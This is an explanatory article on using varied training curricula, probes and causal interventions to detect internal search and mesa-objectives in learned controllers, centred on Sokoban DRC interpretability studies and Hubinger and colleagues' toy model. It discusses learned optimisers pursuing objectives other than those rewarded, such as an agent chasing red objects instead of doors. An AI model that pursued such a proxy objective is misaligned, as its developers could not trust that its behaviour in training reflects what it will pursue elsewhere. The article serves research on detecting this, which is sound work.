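# Training curricula that vary selection pressure to test learned controllers for mesa-optimisation

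## What mesa-optimisation is and why training conditions matter

Mesa-optimisation occurs when a training process, itself a search for a model that performs well, produces a model that runs its own search. The term comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that such a model may search for something other than what its developers rewarded. Whether training produces such a model seems to depend on training conditions such as how varied the tasks are, how large the network is and how heavily training penalises computation before acting. Experimenters can vary these conditions, train a model under each, and examine the models for signs of search.

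### The controller and the process that selects it

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, which *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes as follows. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards to the end of the episode, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a maze, the state might be a map of the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The actions are the four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

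The policy is now usually a neural network. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which the training algorithm adjusts a little at a time to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The trained policy, which turns observations into actions, is called a learned controller.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary that people still use for mesa-optimisation. A textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), explains mesa-optimisers in much the same way. The base optimiser is the training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, that selects the model's parameters. The base objective is the criterion it uses to select them, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

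"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameters, and a route planner is one because it searches through routes. If a base optimiser such as gradient descent finds a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of above). The criterion the network uses to choose among its options is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, which need not contain a separate, smaller agent.

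No programmer writes the mesa-objective down. Hubinger and colleagues express its relation to the base objective in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for whatever objective it has:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta))$$

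The parameters $\theta$ determine a mesa-objective, the network adopts the policy $\pi_\theta$ that best achieves it, and the base optimiser scores that policy by $O_{\text{base}}$. Because the score doesn't depend on the mesa-objective itself, two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score as long as they behave alike in training. The inner alignment problem, as the paper calls it, is to close the gap between the two objectives.

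The behavioural objective is what a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimising. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by inferring a reward function from the system's observed actions. Any system has a behavioural objective, even one with no mesa-objective.

### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

A bottle cap is the standard example of an object that produces an outcome without optimising for it. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is a rigid piece of plastic, and its designer did the searching. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Filan credits the example to the researcher Abram Demski and uses it against a definition on which a system optimises some quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. The cap fits this definition because the water would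 spill or evaporate without it. Filan's second example is a liver, which is too complicated to dismiss as inert. Filan would earn nothing without a working liver, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises Filan's bank balance.

Hubinger and colleagues adopted the bottle-cap example. They point out that the cap's behavioural objective may be no more than "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", which is true of the cap but useless for predicting anything. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so settling the question for a learned controller requires looking inside the network, however long its record of success.

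Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two things people mean by optimisation, only one of which Demski thought the 2019 definition covered. A selection process can try any option in its search space and get feedback on how good it is, and only the final output counts. A control process gets a single run. The model case is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, adjusts its course and follows one path, with every adjustment affecting what it can do next. A thermostat is also a controller in this sense. So is a plant, which manages complicated feats in complicated surroundings even though no one can point to a target inside it. Controllers often use selection internally. A chess program must steer one real game, and it does so by evaluating many possible moves before it plays.

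A missile with a simple model of the world might track its target and represent the aim of hitting it, yet compute its steering from a formula without comparing alternatives. Demski was not sure whether real missiles work this way. Such a controller has something very like a goal, but it falls outside the definition of a mesa-optimiser. One of the 2019 paper's authors defended the narrower definition in the comments under Demski's post, arguing that a system that searches will still output something that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller without search seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this argument and conceded that the damage comes from the behaviour.

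Demski's reply matters for test design because missile-like controllers use no processing power on search, so penalising computation to suppress search could leave them untouched. An experimenter might then remove every mesa-optimiser and still have a competent controller with the wrong goal. For this reason, "learned controller" is the neutral term, covering both trained policies that search and those that steer without searching.

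### Selection pressure and curriculum

A selection pressure is any feature of training that makes one kind of learned algorithm score better, or easier to reach, than another. ("Selection" here refers to the base optimiser choosing among models. Whether the chosen model does any selecting of its own is a separate matter.)

The scoring in the definition acts on behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, gives the example of a circuit in a network that makes grabbing rubbish more likely when rubbish is near. If grabbing it earns high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit. By the same reasoning, training favours internal search when searching produces better-rewarded actions than the alternatives. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules already give perfect play.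 Varied environments should favour search, for reasons that Hubinger and colleagues put into a small mathematical model.

Training may still fail to find an algorithm that would score well, because gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to find only algorithms it can reach through roughly steady improvement. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. They suspect it is a real obstacle for search algorithms, because a large part of one may have to be in place before it improves the score. The architecture can also rule out search. For example, a table that stores a separate answer for every input will never be a mesa-optimiser, whatever the task. The behavioural selection essay makes a related point by comparing training to Bayesian updating, where reward drives the updates but the result also depends on a prior, such as a bias towards simple or fast algorithms.

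A training curriculum is the set of training environments and the order and proportions in which the learner sees them. Narvekar and colleagues define a curriculum broadly as a directed graph, in which each node holds a batch of experience and an arrow from one node to another means that the learner trains on the first before the second, but they note that most people mean an ordering of tasks. Their example is Quick Chess, a game for children that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and works up to full chess.

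Curricula are usually designed to make learning faster or better. A test for mesa-optimisation uses them to change the selection pressures and see whether a different kind of controller results, so even a curriculum that slows learning may be worth running.

### One maze and a thousand mazes

Suppose the route through a maze has 40 junctions, each with a left or right turn. A controller can solve the maze by memorising the 40 turns. It can also solve it by tracing possible routes on the map, comparing them and taking one that reaches the goal. Both controllers follow the same path and collect the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward whether a controller used memory or search.

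With a thousand such mazes in training, a network that memorises the routes must store 40,000 left-or-right instructions and some way of recognising each maze, while the search routine is no longer than before. This shifts the pressure towards search, but how far depends on how much the network can hold, and 40,000 such instructions are not much for a network with several hundred thousand parameters.

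Experiments on memorisation support this. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on a single level of a Zelda-style game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others. Training on more levels helps, but slowly. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game, and tested them on unseen levels. With their baseline network, the gap between training and test performance was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. On randomly generated mazes, the gap was sizeable even after training on 20,000.

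Whether a learned controller memorises a route or searches for one depends on more than the number of training mazes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a maze is long enough, a full list of turns takes more space to write down than a general path-finding routine, so a base optimiser with a strong enough bias towards short programs might find the general routine after seeing only one maze.

Success on new mazes does not show that a controller is searching, either. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually get through any maze without loops, with no memory of the maze and no plan. Rewarding speed puts the wall-follower at a disadvantage, but a controller that sees the whole map can block off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only one corridor is left. In a maze without loops, that corridor is the direct route, and the controller finds it without generating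 and comparing candidate routes.

| Method, in mazes without loops | Training mazes | New mazes | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of turns | Solves as many as the network can hold | Fails | No |
| Following a wall | Solves, often slowly | Solves, often slowly | No |
| Filling in dead ends | Solves directly | Solves directly | No |
| Comparing candidate routes | Solves directly | Solves directly | Yes |

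A recent experiment shows how natural it is to infer planning from success. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained a small recurrent network, with about 500,000 parameters, on mazes whose walls changed between episodes and whose doors opened and closed at random during them. The agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and its routes were close to the shortest possible on average. Dang and Rawlinson argue that the number of mazes makes memorisation unlikely and that simple heuristics would be too slow, and they conclude that the agent learned to plan paths. Their argument against memorisation is good, but their conclusion also assumes that planning is the only remaining explanation, which efficient routes cannot confirm. They also examined the network's recurrent state for computation carried over from one step to the next, and this kind of evidence comes closer to what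 the definition requires.

### Two questions for a test

Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments, for two reasons. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so inducing it then would probably have required an artificial set-up. They also doubted that they would recognise it, because methods for interpreting networks were limited and "optimiser" had no general, precise definition. Filan, looking back on the bottle-cap post later, still knew of no definition that would let someone inspect a controller and decide whether it was an optimiser.

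Researchers have nevertheless found internal plans in trained networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans that influence its moves, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism behind such planning in a Sokoban network. A chess-playing network also represents its future moves, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override this look-ahead.

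A test of a learned controller has to determine separately whether the controller searches and what it searches for. An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. An agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. When the experimenter moves the agent to mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it heads for the red objects.

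That is good evidence about the behavioural objective, but it does not show whether the agent compared routes to the red object or just turned towards the colour at each step. The agent has a mesa-objective only if it compared routes. The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the experimenter had looked inside the network during training and found a complete planned route ending at the red door. This would establish that the agent was searching, but not whether it was seeking the door or the colour.

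## Fixing the criteria and measurements before training

In 2024, researchers at FAR.AI trained a small neural network to play the puzzle game Sokoban. They found a plan inside it but concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. In 2025, several of them analysed the same network in more detail and called it a mesa-optimiser. They changed their conclusion partly because of new evidence and partly because they used a looser standard for what counts as a mesa-optimiser.

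Training many controllers under different conditions gives the experimenter far more opportunity for this kind of drift. Suppose a curriculum produces twenty controllers and all of them represent plans to some degree. A lenient criterion would count all twenty as positive and a strict one would count none, so under either the training conditions would appear to have no effect. Some criterion in between probably splits the controllers as the experimenter predicted, and an experimenter who chooses after seeing the results can pick it without being dishonest. Choosing which layer to probe, how strongly to edit the activations, and how many thinking steps to allow leaves similar freedom, so the experimenter has to fix both the criterion and these measurement settings before the first run.

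### A ladder of findings

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the earlier of the two FAR.AI papers, distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. Combining its definitions with the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser gives four possible findings, each harder to establish than the one before.

Trained heuristics are the lowest level. They are rules that turn the current situation into an action without representing any later action, such as following the wall in a maze. However well a controller performs, it is classified at this level until someone shows that it belongs higher.

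Above heuristics comes a causal plan. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network causally represents one if it passes two tests. The first is prediction:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

$z_t$ stands for the network's current activations, $s_k$ for a state the game may reach later, $a_k$ for the action the controller takes there, and $m$ for a simple model such as logistic regression. In the second test, which is causal, the experimenter edits $z_t$ so that $m$ reads out a different plan, and the controller must then carry out that plan. The definition requires "sufficient accuracy" without giving a number, so each experiment must set its own threshold.

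The next finding is search among plans, in which the network generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation rough. A controller that fills in a maze's dead ends could have a causal plan without searching among several plans.

The highest level is search guided by an internal objective, which makes the network a mesa-optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. To show this, an experimenter would have to find the criterion the network uses to select plans, edit it, and see the network select different plans as a result.

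People apply the words differently. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls a maze network that FAR.AI studied in February 2023 "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but grants that its narrow range of goals makes it a poor model of anything more capable. On the ladder, the same network would have at most a causal plan.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

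Most of the evidence comes from one network design and one game, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse laid out on a grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there. A bad push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the damage shows, so researchers use the game to study planning.

The standard levels, from the Boxoban collection, each have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area. FAR.AI trained its network on 900,000 of them, with a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for each step.

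The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent network, so it keeps a memory that it updates at each step. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is laid out like the game board, with a list of numbers for each square (32 numbers in the networks described here). The network updates every square with the same small filter, which reads the square and its eight neighbours. Each position in the list is called a channel, so a single channel is a map of the board with one number per square. This layout makes it much easier to look for plans, because the memory for a square usually concerns that square or one close by.

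In DRC(D, N), D is the number of ConvLSTM layers and N is the number of ticks, or times the network runs through those layers before each action. DRC(3,3) has three layers and three ticks, so it performs nine layers of computation before each action. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, and the memory carries over from move to move. FAR.AI's version has 1.29 million parameters.

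Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with model-free reinforcement learning, which supplies no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. The DRC solved more levels when they gave it thinking steps, showing it the opening position several times and ignoring its chosen actions before letting it move. They took this as a sign of planning. But a network might improve in the same way by using the time to extract more complicated features of the board without planning, so deciding whether the DRC planned required evidence from inside the network.

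### Probing, watching and intervening

Bush and colleagues supplied that evidence with a three-step procedure. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by the plans when it acts. Each step addresses one of these conditions.

The researchers first had to guess how the network might store a plan. What happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours, so they guessed that the plan would consist of facts about single squares. They chose the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the researchers could assign them only after it ended.

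They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. For a square with memory $g$, the probe computes a score $l_k = w_k^\top g$ for each label $k$ and picks the label with the highest score. With 32 numbers per square and five labels, the probe has only 160 parameters, too few to memorise much. The training data came from 3,000 episodes and the test data from another 1,000.

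A probe can mislead if it computes the future moves itself from the positions of the walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes of the same kind on the raw observation of the board and compared the two kinds by macro F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), and macro F1 averages this score over the five labels. Plain accuracy would have made both kinds of probe look better than they were, because the agent never touches most squares and a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right.

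The probes on the memory did far better than the baseline. When the researchers let the probes see a three-by-three patch of squares instead of one, the baseline improved a good deal but the memory probes hardly improved, so the information about a square's future is stored at that square's position in the memory. A linear probe can't compute much from a small patch of the board, so beating this baseline shows that the network has already made the predictions, but not how it made them.

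For the second step, the researchers decoded the plan at successive moments. In some levels it grew forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and often several parts grew at once. Sometimes the plan began with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan came to match the agent's later behaviour better over those ticks.

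This is the weakest part of the procedure. The evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of selected examples, and a network that repairs a single plan square by square would produce similar pictures.

The third step is the causal intervention. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same end. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. To steer it the other way, they added the probe's own vector to the memory of chosen squares, $g' = g + w_k$, using the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control they repeated everything with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The success rates, in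 per cent, depended on the layer they edited:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent walks the long route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These results place the network on the causal-plan rung with little doubt. They also show that the outcome of a criterion can depend on details such as the layer tested. If the criterion required interventions to succeed at least 30 percentage points more often than the random control, box-pushing would fail at layer 1 but pass at layers 2 and 3. The random control's success rate also varied widely among the five random probes in most of these conditions, with standard deviations between 14 and 38 points.

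### Measurements on harder levels

Simple levels with two obvious routes are an easy test. In its 2024 study, FAR.AI tested a separately trained DRC(3,3) on Boxoban's hard levels, where greedy play fails. This agent was trained for about two billion steps, compared with 250 million for Bush and colleagues' agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network more sparingly. Adding a whole probe vector may push the activations further than necessary, so they looked for the smallest change that would bring the probe's score up to a chosen level $\alpha$. For activations $h$ and a probe vector $p$, that change is

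$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

If the score $h \cdot p$ is below $\alpha$, the edit raises it to exactly $\alpha$. Otherwise, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers set the scores for the competing directions to zero and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. The table gives the results in per cent for four probes, two of which predict the next box the agent will push and the next target it will fill.

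| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe shows that probing alone is not enough. It predicts fairly well, yet editing the network along its direction changes almost nothing. The box-direction probe is different, and it can predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the sequence of pushes as the network's plan because it contains most of what a player needs to solve a level.

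The researchers added the best-case causal measure because many box-direction edits failed when the new push would have got a box stuck, which suggested that the network might be overriding harmful edits. The measure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without creating an obvious deadlock. But three attempts will succeed more often than one, whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. We therefore can't tell from the best-case figure whether deadlocks explain the failures. The average is safer for comparing controllers, and an experimenter who prefers the best case should commit to it in advance.

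Thinking steps helped this network too. Six of them at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit dropped slightly beyond 16. The later FAR.AI paper gives the same 4.7% for ten repeats of the first observation, a small discrepancy that shows why the number of steps should be recorded. The gain came largely from levels in which the network would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target too early and blocked the rest. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate over the extra steps.

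The network also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. On hard levels, the F1 score of its decoded plan rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

A gain from thinking steps is still a poor criterion for a curriculum that compares different architectures. FAR.AI trained a ResNet, which has no memory between moves, on the same game. A box-direction probe reached an F1 of 84.5% on the ResNet, nearly as high as on the DRC. But the ResNet recomputes its plan from scratch at every move and can't use extra thinking steps, so a test based on them would miss the plan.

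The 2024 paper reached a negative conclusion about search itself. It showed the network dropping one plan for another, but found no sign of two plans present at the same time or of a mechanism for choosing between them. Probes were trained to predict the output of the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward. A probe given the whole board could do this almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Predictions from individual squares were much worse, and the values of different plans were not visible in them. The number of thinking steps a level required also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

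They rightly labelled the finding "low confidence". The comparison with A* is weak evidence, since a network that searches in some other way would find different levels hard. The failed value probe shows only that the network doesn't store the value of each plan in the form they looked for.

### Path channels

The second FAR.AI study examined the weights of the same trained DRC(3,3). It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and another version, *Interpreting learned search*, spells out the claim about mesa-optimisation. In that version, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and assigned a meaning to 75 of them.

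Fifty-nine of the 96 channels are what the researchers call path channels. A typical path channel has a high activation at a square if a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others the period from ten to fifty moves ahead, so the network can plan to push one box rightward through a square and later push another downward through it. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%.

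The weights between these channels show how the plan comes about:

1. Filters that read the board start short stretches of path, leading forward from each box and backward from each target.
2. Other filters lengthen each stretch by a square at a time. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the straight line can go no further.
3. Walls and targets add negative values that stop the path. At a dead end the negative values travel back along the route and weaken it, and an alternative at an earlier junction can then take over.
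4. If two directions compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. When they cut the connections between competing directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive in a level with a dead end, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the dead-end test on cases from 512 levels, and the path into the dead end persisted in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones.

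Editing channels according to these labels also controlled the agent better than the earlier probes had. The score rose from the probes' best case of 82.5% to 86.3% for box movements, and from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent movements.

The strength of a path's activation determines whether the path survives, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare this strength to a value function, the part of a planning algorithm that scores plans. If the comparison holds, the network's scores differ from its reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route should score higher, but the path channels don't record length. To show this, the researchers started the network with two partial routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network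 chose the shorter one. In ordinary play the network tends to pick short routes because they connect first.

### Whether the papers disagree about facts or definitions

In 2024 the FAR.AI researchers had found neither simultaneous plans nor a way of deciding between them. A year later they had found both in the same set of weights. The later finding corrects the earlier one and probably also explains why the value probe failed. The researchers had trained the probe to find estimates of future reward, but the scores used to choose between paths are the path activations themselves, which don't reflect all of the reward.

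The mechanism seems to count as search under the 2024 definition, which accepts partial plans and rough evaluation. The network extends several routes, weakens the ones that hit walls and keeps the strongest. But the evidence supports little more than search among routes for a single box, because the network treats each box separately and no one has shown that it compares whole solutions to a level. Much of the difficulty in Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way, and the researchers can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another.

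The claim about mesa-optimisation depends much more on definitions. The 2025 paper describes a mesa-optimiser as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and says that this network settles the question of whether agentic ones exist. Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to have an explicitly represented objective. In a chess program, a programmer can replace the function that scores positions without changing the search. In the DRC, the same activations represent both a path and its score, so there is no obvious separate criterion to replace. An experimenter could edit the channels that mark the targets, but that would change where the network represents the targets, not what makes it send boxes to them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more guarded about the scoring in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, which list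 "sort of a value function" among the parts identified, just before calling the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser.

| Study | Causal plan | Search among plans | Search by an internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Shown, on simple levels | Suggested by examples | Not tested |
| FAR.AI, 2024 | Shown, on hard levels | Looked for and not found | Not shown |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | Shown, down to the weights | Shown for single-box routes | Depends on the definition |

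### Replications in 2026

The path-channel paper includes a partial replication. The FAR.AI team trained DRC(3,3) from four more random starting points and found path channels and extension filters each time, with mutual suppression between directions in most of the networks. The mechanism evidently doesn't depend on one particular training run, but it may still be specific to the DRC, whose board-shaped memory and local filters suit this way of planning unusually well.

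In October 2026, Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reported a test in which teams of AI agents investigated whether a network trained to play Sokoban formed internal plans. The agents could not see Bush and colleagues' earlier findings or use the web. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts before the runs, and the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. The agents did best at probing and less well at interventions, and they did not find that the network plans from both ends.

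Chung also co-authored the original study, so this is not an independent replication, and the agents examined a network someone else had trained. The underlying language models are from 2026, so their training data could have included the 2025 paper. However, other research systems running on some of the same models recovered less than 20%, which would be odd if the models were just reproducing answers from their training data. No independent group appears to have trained a new DRC in 2026 and repeated the whole procedure on it.

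In one study of language models, a stated criterion ruled out a positive result. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) follows up an earlier experiment in which probes on a model's activations predict the animal it will name in its next sentence. The researchers replaced the activations at the probed position, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that leads to a different animal. If the probed features carried a plan, the model should have switched animals, but the features had little causal effect. The paper's first condition for planning is that a feature must influence the planned word, so the researchers concluded that planning was unlikely in this case, though with probes as their only criterion they could have reported a plan.

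### What to settle before the first run

In a curriculum experiment, a sensible minimum is to show that the controller has an internal plan that affects its behaviour, and a sensible target is to show that it searches among plans. Researchers have demonstrated tests for both. Anyone who wants to claim more should define a represented objective before training, including whether the strength of a plan's activation is enough to count as one.

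The released DRC(3,3) can serve as a positive control. An experimenter can run the planned measurements on it first. If they miss the plan it is known to contain, a negative result on a new controller would be little evidence that the controller lacks one. The experimenter should also choose the layer, the probe labels, the number of thinking steps and the method for setting edit strength at this stage. FAR.AI tried a range of strengths for each probe and kept the best, which is fine for finding out whether an effect exists. For a comparison between training conditions, the strength should be tuned on different levels from those in the final test, with the same amount of tuning for every controller.

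The pass mark should be a margin over controls, since even random edits succeeded about 30% of the time in most of Bush and colleagues' conditions. Five random probes were too few to estimate that rate precisely, and running more is easy. The plan also needs an entry for "looked for and not found", separate from "absent". In 2024, the DRC's search mechanism would have belonged under that entry, and recording it as absent would have been wrong.

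## Choosing which pressures to vary and predicting their effects

After setting a criterion for internal search, the experimenter has to choose which training conditions to vary and predict the effect of each. Like the criterion, these predictions need to be written down before training, and for the same reason. Most of the available predictions come from Hubinger and colleagues, who built a small mathematical model of the prediction that varied environments favour search.

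### Diversity as a budget problem

The model counts optimisation power in bits. One bit halves the set of policies under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten. The bits can come from the base optimiser, which spends them during training by tuning the controller's responses, or from the controller, which spends them as it runs by searching for good actions. The model has four quantities:

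- $N$ is the environment diversity, the number of training instances that each need a different policy.
- $P$ is the optimisation power, in bits, that the base optimiser applies over the whole of training. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimisation power the controller applies by its own search in each instance.
- $f(x)$ is what the base optimiser must spend to produce a controller capable of $x$ bits of search.

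Building the search leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning. Tuning for one instance does nothing for another, so each instance gets only $(P - f(x))/N$. The controller searches afresh in whichever instance it faces, and that search contributes its full $x$ every time. The base optimiser then picks the $x$ that gives the largest sum:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

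Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. Improving the search is worthwhile until adding another bit of search takes $N$ bits of training, because one bit of search has the same effect as $N$ bits of tuning.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and several assumptions hold it up:

1. The instances share nothing, so a heuristic tuned for one is useless in the rest.
2. A bit of tuning and a bit of search are worth the same, and performance depends only on their sum.
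3. The cost $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$, because a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment.
4. The base optimiser finds the best $x$. It maximises performance on the worst instance, so it spreads its tuning evenly.
5. The controller's computing power sets a further upper limit on $x$.

As an example, suppose $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. These values make the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured either one for a real network. The condition $f'(x) = N$ becomes $2x = N$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$. However, $x$ can't exceed 100, because 100 bits of search would use up the whole training budget.

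| $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits per instance at the best $x$ | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, the best controller searches a little but gains only 0.25%, so there is hardly any selection pressure to search. With a thousand instances, it gains tenfold.

In this version some search always pays, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. That is unrealistic if half a search algorithm is useless. Suppose instead that any search at all carries a fixed cost of 5,000 bits, so that $f(x) = 5{,}000 + x^2$ for $x > 0$ and $f(0) = 0$. A controller without search still gets $10{,}000/N$ bits per instance. One with $x = N/2$ gets

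$$\frac{10{,}000 - 5{,}000 - N^2/4}{N} + \frac{N}{2} = \frac{5{,}000}{N} + \frac{N}{4}$$

Search wins when $N/4 > 5{,}000/N$, which happens when $N$ is above about 141. At that point the best $x$ jumps from 0 to about 71, the most the remaining budget allows. The jump lands exactly on the limit only because the fixed cost is half the budget. With a fixed cost of 1,000, the threshold would be about 63, and $x$ would jump to 32 and could still increase from there. An experimenter who trained only at $N = 10$, 100 and 1,000 would see no search at the first two values and a lot at the third, and could not tell whether the change was gradual. Training at several values between 100 and 1,000 would show whether it was. Researchers have reported thresholds in task diversity for sequence models, so a threshold here is worth planning for.

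The third assumption is the most worrying. Efficient search exploits the structure of its problem, so a more varied environment may need a search routine with more knowledge built into it. If the difficulty of building an optimiser grew in proportion to diversity, say $f(x) = cNx^2$, the $N$ would cancel and the best $x$ would be $1/(2c)$ at every level of diversity. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this difficulty can't be wholly independent of the environment. The model's main prediction depends on their expectation that environments differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser for them.

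$N$ counts the distinct policies that the levels require, not the levels themselves. If a thousand mazes can all be solved by wall-following, they need only one policy, so $N$ is 1. $N$ also depends on how finely one divides the environment, since levels can share their broad features and differ in every detail. Hubinger and colleagues suggest holding diversity constant at every scale but one, which in a maze experiment could mean varying the wall layout while keeping the size, goal and colours fixed.

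### Penalties on length and on time

According to the compression argument, a penalty on description length will favour search, because instructions for finding a good policy can be much shorter than the policy itself. An experimenter can apply this pressure through weight penalties, weight-sharing or sparse connections. These only approximate a penalty on program length, and a penalty that shrinks every weight a little need not favour a shorter algorithm. The task must also have structure that a shorter algorithm can exploit. A network that has to memorise random labels gains nothing from search, however heavy the penalty, because random labels have no such structure.

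Compression also favours mesa-objectives that are simple to represent. Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong objectives will usually be simpler to represent than the right one, so the compression that yields more mesa-optimisers may also make their objectives more likely to be wrong.

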